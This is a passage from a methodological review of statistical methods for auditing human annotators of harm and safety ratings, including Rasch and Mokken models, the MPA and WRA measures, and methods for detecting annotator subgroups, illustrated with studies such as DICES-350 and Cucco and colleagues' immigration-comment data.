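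The many-facet model has also been applied to a small set of safety ratings. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues randomly sampled five raters and 100 conversations from DICES-350. This gave them 500 pairs of rater and conversation, compared with 36,400 in the full filtered table. Each pair has five answers about areas of harm and one overall rating, all coded 0 for No, 1 for Unsure and 2 for Yes.

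The five raters' estimates ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a gap of 2.49. If the rater at 1.66 was equally likely to answer No or Unsure, the odds that the rater at −0.83 would choose Unsure over No were about 12 to 1. Niu and colleagues subtract the rater's term, so the rater they call most severe, at 1.66, is the one who found almost no harm. In the sense of strictness used here, that rater is the most lenient.

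Pairs of these raters gave identical answers between 28% and 63% of the time, yet every infit value was between 0.89 and 1.16. Each rater therefore seems to have applied a personal standard fairly consistently. However, the overall rating in DICES-350 is determined by the answers about specific harms, so the six answers are not independent given severity. This dependence probably inflates the reported reliability of 0.99 for the differences between raters, although the raters clearly did differ.

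Niu and colleagues also looked for patterns in the scores that their model left unexplained, and concluded that the six questions strongly reflect several dimensions of safety. The largest pattern accounted for 27% of the remaining variance. With six questions, that corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 1.6, which is below the paper's own cut-off of 2 for a second dimension. Five raters and 100 conversations are too few to determine whether the questions measure more than one dimension.

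*VetScore* has a much larger sample and lets thresholds differ between annotators. Fifteen veterinary students and practitioners scored 4,068 claims from AI-written answers, with three annotators per claim. They rated how much harm could result if a claim was wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467.

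The annotators' overall strictness was similar, but their thresholds differed substantially. One student's thresholds were out of order, which means that at least one score was not that student's most likely choice at any level of harm. One practitioner had low agreement with several colleagues. Infit and outfit were close to 1 for all 15 annotators, so inconsistent scoring does not seem to explain the disagreement. A single strictness number would have missed most of the differences among these annotators.

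To combine the ratings, *VetScore* averages the thresholds of all 15 annotators to create a standard annotator, then calculates the score this annotator would be expected to give each claim. A claim with an adjusted score of 3.43 has an even chance of getting at least a 4 from the standard annotator, so the study uses 3.43 as its cut-off for high harm. The adjusted scores are still uncertain, because each rests on only three ratings. Reliability was 0.76 for the differences between claims and 0.99 for the differences between annotators.

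The acceptable range for fit statistics also varies between these studies. *VetScore* uses 0.4 to 1.2, Niu and colleagues use 0.5 to 1.5, and Wind uses 0.80 to 1.20. An annotator with an infit of 1.3 would pass under Niu and colleagues' range but fail under the other two.

### Is strictness a stable trait?

Any correction for strictness assumes that annotators keep applying the same standard. *Rater effects*, a journal editorial, describes raters who shift between harsh and lenient depending on, for example, the task or the group being rated. The experiment in *Activating the Annotator* suggests that a short exercise before the task can also affect the standard they apply.

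The experiment involved 104 annotators and 30 social media posts about immigration, religion or gender, which the researchers had written to be ambiguous. Sixty annotators first read about a public dispute, discussed their own experience of the topic with a chatbot, and received a short first-person account based on that conversation. The other 44 skipped this exercise. Everyone then scored ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The average score was 3.12 after the exercise and 2.78 without it (p = 0.029, counting each annotator once). "Clearly harmful" made up 17.3% of the labels after the exercise and 9.5% without it.

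A larger share of the first group scored posts about immigration, which could have affected the overall averages. But this imbalance does not explain the whole difference, because 25 of the 30 posts had a higher average after the exercise.

The exercise may have reminded annotators of things that made them notice harm they would otherwise have missed. They may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, since people who have just discussed their experiences of prejudice may feel expected to find the posts harmful. Psychologists call this a demand characteristic.

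The study's main argument against this explanation is that the labels became more varied, whereas pressure towards one expected answer might have made them more alike. Entropy, which measures how evenly the labels are spread over the five options, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits per post. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it is not decisive, because the labels would also spread out if only some annotators noticed the pressure or responded to it.

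No annotator scored the posts both with and without the exercise, so the experiment cannot show that any individual's strictness changed. It does suggest that a pool's average strictness depends on what happens just before the task. If everyone shifted by the same amount, the annotators would keep their order of strictness, and an analyst could account for the shift by adding a facet for the version of the task.

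The results by topic suggest that the change was less uniform. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33. For posts about gender, it barely moved, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the entropy rose more than for any other topic, apparently because some annotators found the posts more harmful and others less. Each topic had only six to ten posts, so these figures are only suggestive. If the pattern is real, using a strictness estimate from one version of the task to correct scores from another would introduce errors that vary by topic. A developer who changes the instructions or the interface should therefore re-estimate strictness, preferably with some cases that the same annotators have scored before.

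### What a fixed curve can hide

Fit statistics are averages, so errors in one part of the scale can cancel errors in another. The annotator who dismisses many of the most extreme cases as jokes is an example. An analyst divides the cases into five equal groups, at severities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and fits the S-shaped curve that matches the annotator's labels best:

| Severity of the group | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
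|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the annotator flags | 5% | 25% | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Share the fitted curve predicts | 15% | 28% | 46% | 66% | 81% |

The curve is wrong by 21 percentage points for the most severe cases. Yet infit and outfit are both about 1.0, the ideal value, because the labels in the last group deviate from the curve more than the model predicts, and those in the first and fourth groups deviate less by almost exactly the same total amount. With 70 cases in each group, the monotonicity check would easily detect the fall from 85% to 60%.

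This is the main argument for the nonparametric methods. Wind's 2017 module makes the related point that researchers do not have a good understanding of how raters turn what they perceive into a score. That process depends on the rubric, the scale and the rater's own characteristics, so there is little reason to expect a particular formula to describe it.

Unlike Mokken's method, the formula can give each case an adjusted score with a margin of error, and each annotator an estimate that a supervisor can use in training. It can also put annotators who have scored different cases on a common scale, provided that enough cases or annotators link them. *VetScore* depends on this because three annotators from a changing group scored each of its claims. A rest score would be the sum of the other two annotators' scores, and those two people would change from claim to claim. Comparing the sums would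 bring back the differences in strictness that the analyst wants to remove.

When the table of ratings is complete, there is little reason to choose between nonparametric and parametric models. The analyst can run Mokken's checks first, look for crossing curves, and fit a parametric model only if a single strictness number seems defensible or the analyst wants each annotator's thresholds. A developer who needs only a ranking can stop after the checks, because the sum scores give the same ranking as a Rasch model.

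When the table is incomplete, a parametric model may be the only practical option, but the analyst can still check the shape of its curve against the data. Wind's 2014 study describes a plot that compares each group's observed average with the model's expected curve, with a 95% confidence band around the curve. For the annotator in the table, with 70 cases per group, the band at the highest severity would run from about 72% to 90%, and the observed 60% would fall well below it.

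## The checks compared on real safety ratings

Mishra and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) provide the fullest comparison of these methods on harm ratings. They compared four established measures (Mokken's H, discrimination in the graded response model and two common measures of ranking) with two new ones. They conclude that the established measures show whether raters can separate mild cases from severe ones, but not whether each higher score means more harm. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for H than for the other three.

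### The images and the comments

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The raters came from 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 images, so the roughly 21 people in each group together covered most of the set. Raters scored each image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for their own view and once for how they thought others would see it.

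Five trained raters (the "experts" below) had already labelled every image safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that had split opinion, so the set is harder to label than ordinary traffic. On average, 4.09 of the five experts gave an image the same label, compared with the 3.44 expected if each had tossed a coin.

The second dataset has no expert labels. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected ratings of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, on a scale from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They report five ratings per comment, which would require 538,100 ratings, but they also report 17,280 participants who rated 20 comments each, which would supply only 345,600. Mishra and colleagues grouped these raters by age, sexuality and the importance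 of religion in their lives.

Mishra and colleagues use H in only one of their three comparisons, which checks each group's image ratings against those of the rest of the crowd. They left it out of the comparison with experts because H requires a standard that comes from the ratings themselves. They don't explain why it is absent from the toxicity results, but missing ratings are a likely reason. Standard Mokken analysis requires a complete table, and five ratings per comment are too few to include one from every group. The image table also has gaps, since the average group rated 936 of the 1,000 images, and the researchers don't explain how they handled those gaps when calculating H.

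### Expert and crowd references

Both new measures need reference labels that divide the cases into safe and unsafe. The *expert reference* treats each of the five experts' labels for an image as a separate reference label. If two of the five experts called an image unsafe, even an ideal rater's score for it will match "unsafe" only 40% of the time. Images on which the experts disagree therefore lower every rater's results.

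The *crowd reference* uses the scores of everyone outside the group being assessed, much as the rest score does. Mishra and colleagues convert those scores to yes-or-no labels at four boundaries (at least 1, at least 2, at least 3, and 4), compute each measure at every boundary, and average the results.

### Conditioning in opposite directions

Mokken's monotonicity, as Koopman and colleagues state it, concerns how the probability of each score depends on a case's severity. Mishra and colleagues also want to infer severity from the score. If a rater gives one image a 3 and another a 2, the first should be more likely to be severe.

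The two requirements can come apart. Suppose that half the cases are mild and half are severe, and an annotator scores them from 0 to 2 with these probabilities:

| Score | Mild cases | Severe cases | Share of cases with this score that are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

Mokken's monotonicity holds because severe cases are more likely than mild ones to get at least a 1 (0.9 against 0.4) and to get a 2 (0.4 against 0.3). But cases scored 1 are more likely to be severe than cases scored 2 are. The excitable annotators in the discussion of sum scores had the same fault.

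With two levels of severity, the score-to-severity requirement is the stricter one. If every higher score is better evidence of severity, severe cases must also be more likely to reach each score, but the reverse does not follow. The Rasch and graded response models both impose the stricter requirement, so neither could fit this annotator, who gives mild cases a 2 three times as often as a 1 but gives severe cases a 2 less often than a 1.

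As with sum scores, a single cut-off is still safe to use on this annotator's ratings, but a developer who treats a 2 as worse than a 1 would be wrong more often than right.

### Monotonic precision area

*Monotonic precision area*, or MPA, measures how strongly the share of unsafe cases rises from each score to the next. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each score *s*, find the share of "unsafe" reference labels among the cases to which the rater gave exactly *s*. This is Precision(s).
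2. For each lower score *i*, take the highest precision at any score up to *i* and subtract it from Precision(s).
3. Add up those differences:

   Y(s) = Σ [Precision(s) − max Precision(j)], over all i < s, with the maximum over j ≤ i

4. Add Y(s) over all scores and divide by the largest total possible, which is 6 on a five-point scale and 2 on a three-point scale. A negative result becomes 0.

For the annotator in the table, Y(1) is 0.83 − 0.14, or 0.69. Y(2) is the sum of two differences, 0.57 − 0.14 = 0.43 and 0.57 − 0.83 = −0.26, which is 0.17. Adding Y(1) and Y(2) gives 0.86, and dividing by 2 gives an MPA of 0.43. The calculation leaves out scores the annotator never used.

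Precision and MPA both depend on how common severe cases are. If only 10% of cases were severe and the annotator behaved the same way, MPA would fall from 0.43 to 0.11.

### Weighted recall area

*Weighted recall area*, or WRA, starts from severity, as Mokken's approach does. At each score, it multiplies the share of safe cases that scored lower by the share of unsafe cases that got exactly that score:

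WRA = Σ P(S < s | safe) × P(S = s | unsafe)

This is the probability that a random unsafe case scores strictly higher than a random safe one. For the annotator in the table, it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58, and it would stay at 0.58 if severe cases became rarer.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a standard measure for classifiers, is the same probability except that it counts a tie as half a success. Ties make up 23% of the pairs in this example, so AUROC is 0.58 plus half of 0.23, or about 0.70. Kendall's tau, another standard measure, compares the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

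Mishra and colleagues combine MPA and WRA in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

### Simulated raters

Mishra and colleagues first tried the new measures on simulated data, alongside AUROC, Kendall's tau and two other standard measures. Thirty simulated raters scored 1,000 cases from 0 to 4. Each rater's scores depended on the case's severity and the rater's tendency to score high or low. Thirty simulated experts, each with a different cut-off, supplied the reference labels.

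In one variant, the raters lowered some of their scores of 2 or more. WRA fell considerably, but MPA hardly changed because the cases mostly stayed in the same order. In another variant, the raters gave highly severe cases a random score above 0 and everything else a 0. MPA fell considerably, while WRA and the standard measures hardly changed. The pattern was the same on longer scales of up to 25 levels.

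A developer would want to know about the fault in the second variant, since a 4 from such a rater means no more than a 1. However, the simulations did not include H or the graded response model, so they provide no direct evidence about either.

### Results on the real ratings

On the images, with experts as the reference, Kendall's tau and AUROC both correlated above 0.7 with WRA. On the toxicity ratings, Kendall's tau, AUROC and graded response discrimination all correlated above 0.7 with WRA, and the correlations with MPA were below 0.1. AUROC and WRA are correlated almost by definition, because they differ only in how they treat ties. Mishra and colleagues give no correlation for H. They plot it for the 30 groups and state that it reflects broad distinctions but not fine ones.

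In the toxicity data, groups for whom religion was important had consistently lower MPA, and Mishra and colleagues report the same trend for groups of LGBTQ+ raters. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest harmonic means. Mishra and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Kumar and colleagues, that younger participants may be the most familiar with the slang and some of the styles of attack. There are few reference ratings here, since a comment with five ratings has at most four from outside any group.

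Agreement on the images was low everywhere. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 within the ethnic, age and gender groups, and from 0.23 to 0.25 between each group and everyone else. Some narrower groups were slightly more cohesive, such as white women, who agreed with each other at 0.29 and with everyone else at 0.26. A rater's demographic group therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

Results also varied by type of harm. Mishra and colleagues compared ten broad groups (five ethnicities, three age bands and two genders) with the experts:

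| Type of harm | MPA | WRA | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.34 to 0.52 | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.44 to 0.59 |
| Violent | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Bias | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.27 to 0.37 |

Bias scored lowest, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to its being harder to judge objectively. The rarity of unsafe labels may also contribute, because the gap between bias and violence is mostly in MPA, which falls when unsafe labels are rare, and they were probably rarest for bias. Rastogi and colleagues report that the expert majority and two automated classifiers all labelled 307 of the 450 bias images safe, compared with 87 of the 250 violent ones. The ranges for bias and violence overlap on WRA, which does not depend on how common unsafe labels are. Sexual content clearly scored highest on both measures.

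Small differences between groups deserve caution. Mishra and colleagues report that Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to bias, and suggest that the guidelines may reflect those groups' experiences. But the harmonic mean was 0.296 for Black raters and 0.294 for White raters, a gap well inside the reported margin of 0.01. Even that margin looks narrow, since a simple percentage from 250 images would have a margin of about six percentage points.

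### Black raters, the crowd and the experts

The study's most important result is that different groups scored lowest on the same ratings when the reference changed. With experts as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, though their WRA was similar to that of other groups. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, the groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures.

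Mishra and colleagues suggest this is because the crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the experts' guidelines cover them. The agreement figures fit this explanation. Black raters agreed with each other about as much as members of other ethnic groups did (0.26), but had the lowest agreement with raters outside their group (0.23). If they had been careless, they should have agreed less with each other too. Stricter scoring by Black raters may account for part of the gap. Rastogi and colleagues found a 0.57 probability that a Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's.

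This shows the danger of relying on the pool's own ratings, as H and the rest score do. An auditor with only those ratings might have concluded that Black raters were the least reliable in the pool and removed them, losing judgments that the expert labels partly support.

The experts are not a neutral standard either. By majority vote, they rated only 24% of the images unsafe, and they rated many bias images safe that the wider crowd considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the experts, so nobody can tell how much their labels reflect the guidelines and how much they reflect their own backgrounds. An auditor who has both references should report results against each, because a group that does badly on one and well on the other has probably noticed something missing from the first.

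### Does H miss fine distinctions?

Mishra and colleagues are right that H can be high for an annotator who makes only coarse distinctions. Annotator C in the invented table, who used only the top and bottom scores, had an H of 1 with both A and B. Mokken's monotonicity check would not reveal this coarseness, because C passes it too.

But the study did not report the monotonicity check. It compared H, which summarises how strongly an annotator's scores rise with other people's, with MPA, which Mishra and colleagues designed to detect scores that fail to rise. Mokken's method uses the separate monotonicity check to detect such failures. Mishra and colleagues also object that item response models assume monotonicity and so obscure violations of it. That is true of the graded response model, but Mokken's check tests the data for violations.

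Mokken's monotonicity check would have caught only some of the problems. It would miss the annotator who scores severe cases 1 more often than 2, because those ratings still satisfy monotonicity. To catch that problem, an analyst has to calculate the share of severe cases at each exact score. This is the first step of MPA, and it is worth adding to any audit that has a usable reference.

The later steps are harder to defend, because MPA also depends on how evenly a rater uses the scale. Suppose that the crowd agrees perfectly on five equally common levels of severity, from 0 to 4. One annotator gives every case the crowd's exact score. Three others can tell only whether a case belongs to levels 0 to 2 or to levels 3 and 4, and they differ in how they write this down:

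| Annotator | H with a crowd member | AUROC | WRA | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the crowd's exact score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Gives the milder cases 0 and the others 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Gives the milder cases 0 and the others a random score from 1 to 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Gives the milder cases a random score from 0 to 2 and the others a random 3 or 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

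(AUROC, WRA and MPA are averages over the four boundaries.)

The last three annotators know the same thing about each case, and they have the same AUROC. Their MPA ranges from 0.10 to 0.63 and rises with the amount of random noise they add. H falls as the noise increases, so it responds to noise that does not affect AUROC.

H does have the weakness that Mishra and colleagues describe, since the first two annotators both get a 1. But a low MPA can mean that a rater's higher scores are poor evidence of harm, or only that the rater avoids some of the scores. The near-zero correlations between MPA and the other measures could therefore mean that the other measures overlook fine distinctions, or that MPA largely measures scale use.

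Mishra and colleagues have more direct evidence for one group, East Asian raters. They plotted these raters' precision against score, using experts as the reference, and precision did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. A plot like this is easier to interpret than MPA because it shows where on the scale the problem lies.

### Groups, not individuals

Mishra and colleagues pooled each group's scores and treated the group as a single rater, so none of these results is an audit of an individual annotator. Where a group had several scores for an image, they took the most common one and broke ties at random. But 31,980 ratings across 30 groups and 1,000 images is about one rating per group per image, so for most images a narrow group's score came from a single member.

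Such a column mixes the standards of about 21 people. If a strict member gives a mild image a 2 and a lenient member gives a worse image a 1, the column puts the two images in the wrong order, even though neither person misordered any images. Differences in strictness within a group can therefore lower all of these measures, even if every member orders the images perfectly. A group with a low H may contain careless raters, reliable raters with different thresholds, or people who see harm differently from the crowd.

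The image ratings are too sparse to audit individual raters in any case. Two raters from different groups share only two or three images on average, far too few for a pairwise H. A monotonicity check on one person's 50 images, at the default settings of the mokken package, would put all the images in one group, leaving no other group to compare it with. The toxicity data are even sparser, with 20 comments per person. This also limits Mishra and colleagues' suggestion that developers use the new measures to choose individual raters, because MPA needs enough cases at every score.

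### Other recent uses of Mokken scaling

Mishra and colleagues' study appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that applies Mokken's coefficient to people's safety ratings. The most similar studies use it to find faulty questions in AI benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derived one warning signal from the item version of H and two from correlations. One of their nine benchmarks was AIR-Bench, which tests how 41 models respond to 5,693 harmful prompts. They used average correlation, not H, to choose the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark for expert review. The AIR-Bench reviewer found a prompt that used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds got better safety scores. The fault was in the prompt, and the study did not assess any human annotators.

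A second benchmark study, *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026), compared more than 100 statistics, including H and several measures of monotonicity violations, by how well they picked out questions that earlier reviews had marked as faulty. It used repeated samples of 50 models and 200 questions from three benchmarks. H had an average rank of about 35. The total size of a question's monotonicity violations ranked about 60th, the number of violations 65th, and the number of statistically significant violations 111th. The best statistic, with an average rank of 13, was a new coefficient that measures how much of the variation in one question's results can be explained by a rising function of another question's results.

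If annotators behave like exam questions, H is the better first filter when there are only a few dozen cases, and the monotonicity check needs more data to be useful. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong answer key is a gross fault, like a reversed scale, unlike a thoughtful annotator's disagreement with the crowd about one kind of harm. Hardy and colleagues did not test for faults that affect only some groups.

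Researchers who audit AI judges have so far preferred parametric models. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits the graded response model, treating differently worded versions of the judge's instructions as the test items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate many-facet Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries. *Rating the Raters* applies a similar approach to AI ratings of hate speech. Mokken's checks would be easy to add to such studies because a language model can score every case, which gives the complete table of ratings that both of Mishra and colleagues' datasets lack.

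## Noise or a different ordering: finding groups of annotators

An annotator with a low H may be scoring carelessly, or may be consistently ranking the cases in a different order from most of the pool. H alone cannot distinguish the two, because it measures only how well an annotator's scores fit with everyone else's.

### A coherent minority

Suppose five annotators score six cases from 0 to 5. Three of them give the scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other two give 3, 4, 5, 0, 1, 2. The two groups agree on the order within the first three cases and within the last three, but the minority considers the first three worse than the last three. The minority may have recognised coded slurs that the majority missed, or misread the instructions.

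| | H |
|---|---|
| Two annotators from the same group | 1 |
| Two annotators from different groups | −0.54 |
| Each majority annotator's own coefficient | 0.23 |
| Each minority annotator's own coefficient | −0.16 |
| The whole pool | 0.07 |

An auditor who required each annotator's H to be at least 0.3 would reject all five, even though each group is perfectly coherent. If the two minority annotators had been guessing instead, the pool's H would have averaged about 0.30, so a coherent minority can lower H more than one that guesses.

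The pairwise values are more helpful because guessers have an H near 0 with everyone, including each other, whereas the two minority annotators have an H of 1 with each other. But a lone dissenter has no such partner, and two annotators who copy each other or make the same mistake will also have a high H.

### Sorting annotators automatically

Mokken's automated selection procedure searches for such groups. Mokken designed it to sort questions into scales, and when annotators take the place of questions it sorts annotators. Koopman, Zijlstra and Van der Ark (2022), in *A Two-Step, Test-Guided Mokken Scale Analysis, for Nonclustered and Clustered data*, describe how it works:

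1. Choose a minimum for each annotator's own coefficient, usually 0.3.
2. Start a group with the pair that has the highest H, provided that it reaches the minimum and is significantly above 0.
3. Add the annotator who gives the enlarged group the highest H. The newcomer's H with every member must be significantly above 0, and their own coefficient within the group must reach the minimum.
4. Repeat step 3 until nobody else qualifies.
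5. Start another group from the remaining annotators, and stop when no pair qualifies. Anyone left over is "unscalable".

With enough cases, this would separate the three majority annotators from the two in the minority, but six cases are too few. The test statistic for a pair is their correlation multiplied by √(N − 1), where N is the number of cases, so with six cases even a perfect correlation gives only 2.24. Correcting for testing ten pairs raises the required value from 1.64 to about 2.58. Sixty cases with the same pattern would be more than enough.

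The original procedure tests whether an annotator's coefficient is above 0, but not whether it is above the chosen minimum. An annotator with a true coefficient of 0.25 can therefore get in by luck. The 2022 version adds the missing test:

z = (H_j − c) / SE

Here *c* is the minimum and SE is the standard error of H_j. This excludes more weak annotators, but in a small sample it also excludes some good ones.

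Koopman and colleagues compared the two versions on a questionnaire about well-being at school, with seven questions about teachers and six about classmates. They used answers from 639 students:

| Minimum | Original procedure | With the added test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | One group of all 13 questions | Two groups, none left out |
| 0.30 | Two groups, none left out | Two groups, two questions left out |
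| 0.50 | Two groups, two questions left out | Three groups, three questions left out |

The procedure finds one, two or three groups, depending on the minimum and the version. On the full dataset, which covered 814 school classes instead of 30, the version with the added test found two groups and left no question out, so the two exclusions at 0.30 were probably due to the small sample. An annotator whom the procedure leaves out in a small audit is likewise not necessarily unreliable.

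The usual advice is to try every minimum from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05 and see how the groups change. If there is one ordering, a single large group typically shrinks as the minimum rises. If there are several, the large group splits.

Even then, the number of groups may not equal the number of orderings, because it also depends on how strongly the orderings correlate and how sharply annotators respond to severity. The 50 weak annotators in the earlier example, each with an H of 0.17, shared one ordering, but the procedure would leave all of them unscalable at a threshold of 0.3.

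### Why standard checks miss a second dimension

The minority of two is easy to detect because its scores correlate negatively with the majority's, and a single latent variable cannot explain that. Two orderings that are unrelated or positively related are harder to detect.

Suppose five annotators respond only to violence, five respond only to bias, and the two harms are unrelated. The rest score for an annotator who responds to violence includes four others who do the same, so it tends to rise with violence, while the other five only add noise. This annotator's labels therefore rise with the rest score and pass the monotonicity check. Correlations between the two groups are zero, so a check for negative correlations finds nothing either. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023) prove in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models* that this holds for a broad class of models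 with several independent dimensions and yes-or-no labels.

Requiring a minimum H would reveal the two groups in this example, because H between them is 0. But if violent cases also tend to be biased, every pair of annotators can be positively related, and H can exceed 0.3 even though there are two dimensions.

A more sensitive test compares two annotators only on cases that the rest of the pool scored similarly. If one latent variable explains all the labels, the two annotators' labels cannot be negatively related among those cases. They can be negatively related if violence and bias are separate variables, because among cases with similar scores, the more violent ones tend to be less biased. An annotator who responds to violence then flags cases that an annotator who responds to bias passes.

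The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed a version of this test in 1984 that uses the plain sum of the other scores. Ellis and Sijtsma's version, called CARP (conditioning on added regression predictions), gives more weight to the annotators who best predict the chosen pair:

1. Split the cases at random into a training set and a test set.
2. In the training set, use linear regression to predict each of the two annotators' labels from everyone else's.
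3. Add the two predictions for each case, and use the totals to divide the test set into ten groups.
4. Test whether the two annotators' labels are negatively related within those groups.

The weighting helps most when one group of questions is small. In simulations with 24 questions and 5,000 test-takers, CARP detected the second dimension in 63% of runs when only three questions belonged to it, compared with 23% for the unweighted test. When the questions were evenly divided, CARP detected it in 95% of runs and the unweighted test in nearly all runs. The false alarm rate stayed at or below about 5%.

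These figures are for a pair that the researchers knew came from different groups. An auditor usually doesn't know which pair to choose. *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT* (Ellis, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2025) examines how to combine the results from different pairs into one test. The larger obstacle for safety work is the number of cases. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, far fewer than the 5,000 cases in these simulations, and power falls as the sample shrinks. Also, CARP is designed for yes-or-no labels, so an auditor would have to recode graded scores.

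### Ten annotators and 3,000 comments on immigration

Cucco and colleagues provide the clearest example of annotator groups in real harm labels. Ten annotators with minimal training labelled 3,000 Italian comments on immigration. They unanimously labelled 23.8% of the comments not racist and 5.2% racist, and disagreed on the other 71%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, which is unreliable by conventional cut-offs.

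Cucco and colleagues then fitted a model that sorts annotators into groups and gives each group its own severity scale. The probability that annotator *j* calls a comment racist is:

P(X_j = 1 | θ) = Φ(λ_j θ − γ_j)

Here θ is the comment's severity on the scale of the annotator's group, λ_j is the annotator's discrimination, and γ_j sets how severe a comment must be before the annotator flags it. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the graded response model. The response functions are therefore parametric. "Nonparametric" in the paper's title refers to the number of groups, which the analyst does not fix in advance. The model estimates it from the data using a Dirichlet process.

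The model found two groups, whose severity scales had a correlation of 0.60. In the table, the threshold is the severity at which an annotator has an even chance of flagging a comment (γ_j divided by λ_j), in standard deviations from the average comment:

| Group | Annotator | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| 1 | A4 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | A5 | 2.25 | 0.63 |
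| 1 | A6 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | A7 | 1.47 | 0.02 |
| 1 | A9 | 1.68 | −0.05 |
| 2 | A2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 2 | A3 | 1.67 | 0.95 |
| 2 | A8 | 1.89 | 0.02 |
| 2 | A10 | 1.42 | −0.08 |

No annotator appears to be guessing, since a guesser's discrimination would be close to 0. Each group contains both strict and lenient annotators, so strictness alone doesn't explain the split. If severity is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.60 means the groups would disagree about 30% of the time on which of two randomly chosen comments is worse.

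The comments that both groups considered racist contained offensive language and stereotypes, while those that neither group considered racist were mostly neutral news reporting. The groups disagreed on comments that used more political vocabulary and tended to give opinions about news events. Cucco and colleagues conclude that the boundary between legitimate opinion and racist rhetoric is contested. They compared only the most distinctive words in each set of comments, so their results do not explain why the groups disagreed.

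Mokken's procedure might have missed this division. The published estimates imply the following values of H:

| Pair | Groups | Strictness | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A7 and A9 | Same | Similar | 0.53 |
| A7 and A8 | Different | Similar | 0.29 |
| A1 and A8 | Different | Very different (A8 flags far more comments) | 0.56 |

A gap in strictness between two annotators raises their H, so A1 and A8, who belong to different groups, have a higher H than A7 and A9, who belong to the same group. On these estimates, all ten annotators would have coefficients above 0.3 and could form a single Mokken scale.

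The evidence for two groups has limits. Cucco and colleagues show that the model fits better when the two scales can correlate than when they cannot, but they do not report how well a single scale fits. The model places each annotator in exactly one group, so it cannot represent someone who shares both outlooks. It also does not account for annotators who sometimes flag comments at random or miss obvious racism because they are tired, though Cucco and colleagues suggest adding this. The ten annotators had similar backgrounds, so a more varied pool might divide differently.

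### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers disagree about what such a division means. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), the assumption that each case has one correct label and that any other label is an error has long dominated machine learning. This assumption is reasonable when annotators apply a written policy. If the policy prohibits instructions for making a weapon, an annotator who approves them is wrong, even if they do so consistently.

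The opposing view is that several labels can be legitimate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. It assumes that people usually give their best judgment and that labels differ because a case is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, or more than one answer is correct. Cucco and colleagues similarly treat their low alpha as evidence of several perspectives. But careless annotation also produces a low alpha, so that interpretation needs support from the model's results.

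An annotator can also have a stable view but express it unreliably. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as the result of several factors, including the annotator's lasting interpretation of the case, the case's ambiguity, the annotator's general habits, and momentary lapses. An auditor needs more than a single round of labels to distinguish a lasting interpretation from a lapse.

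### Rating the same cases twice

Asking annotators to rate the same cases again after a delay gives the most direct evidence. An annotator with a different but stable ordering should largely reproduce it, while one who was guessing should not.

Few projects measure how often annotators agree with themselves. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 relevant ones that reported it. In the paper's own experiment, 16 people labelled 50 texts as offensive or not and repeated the task two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time.

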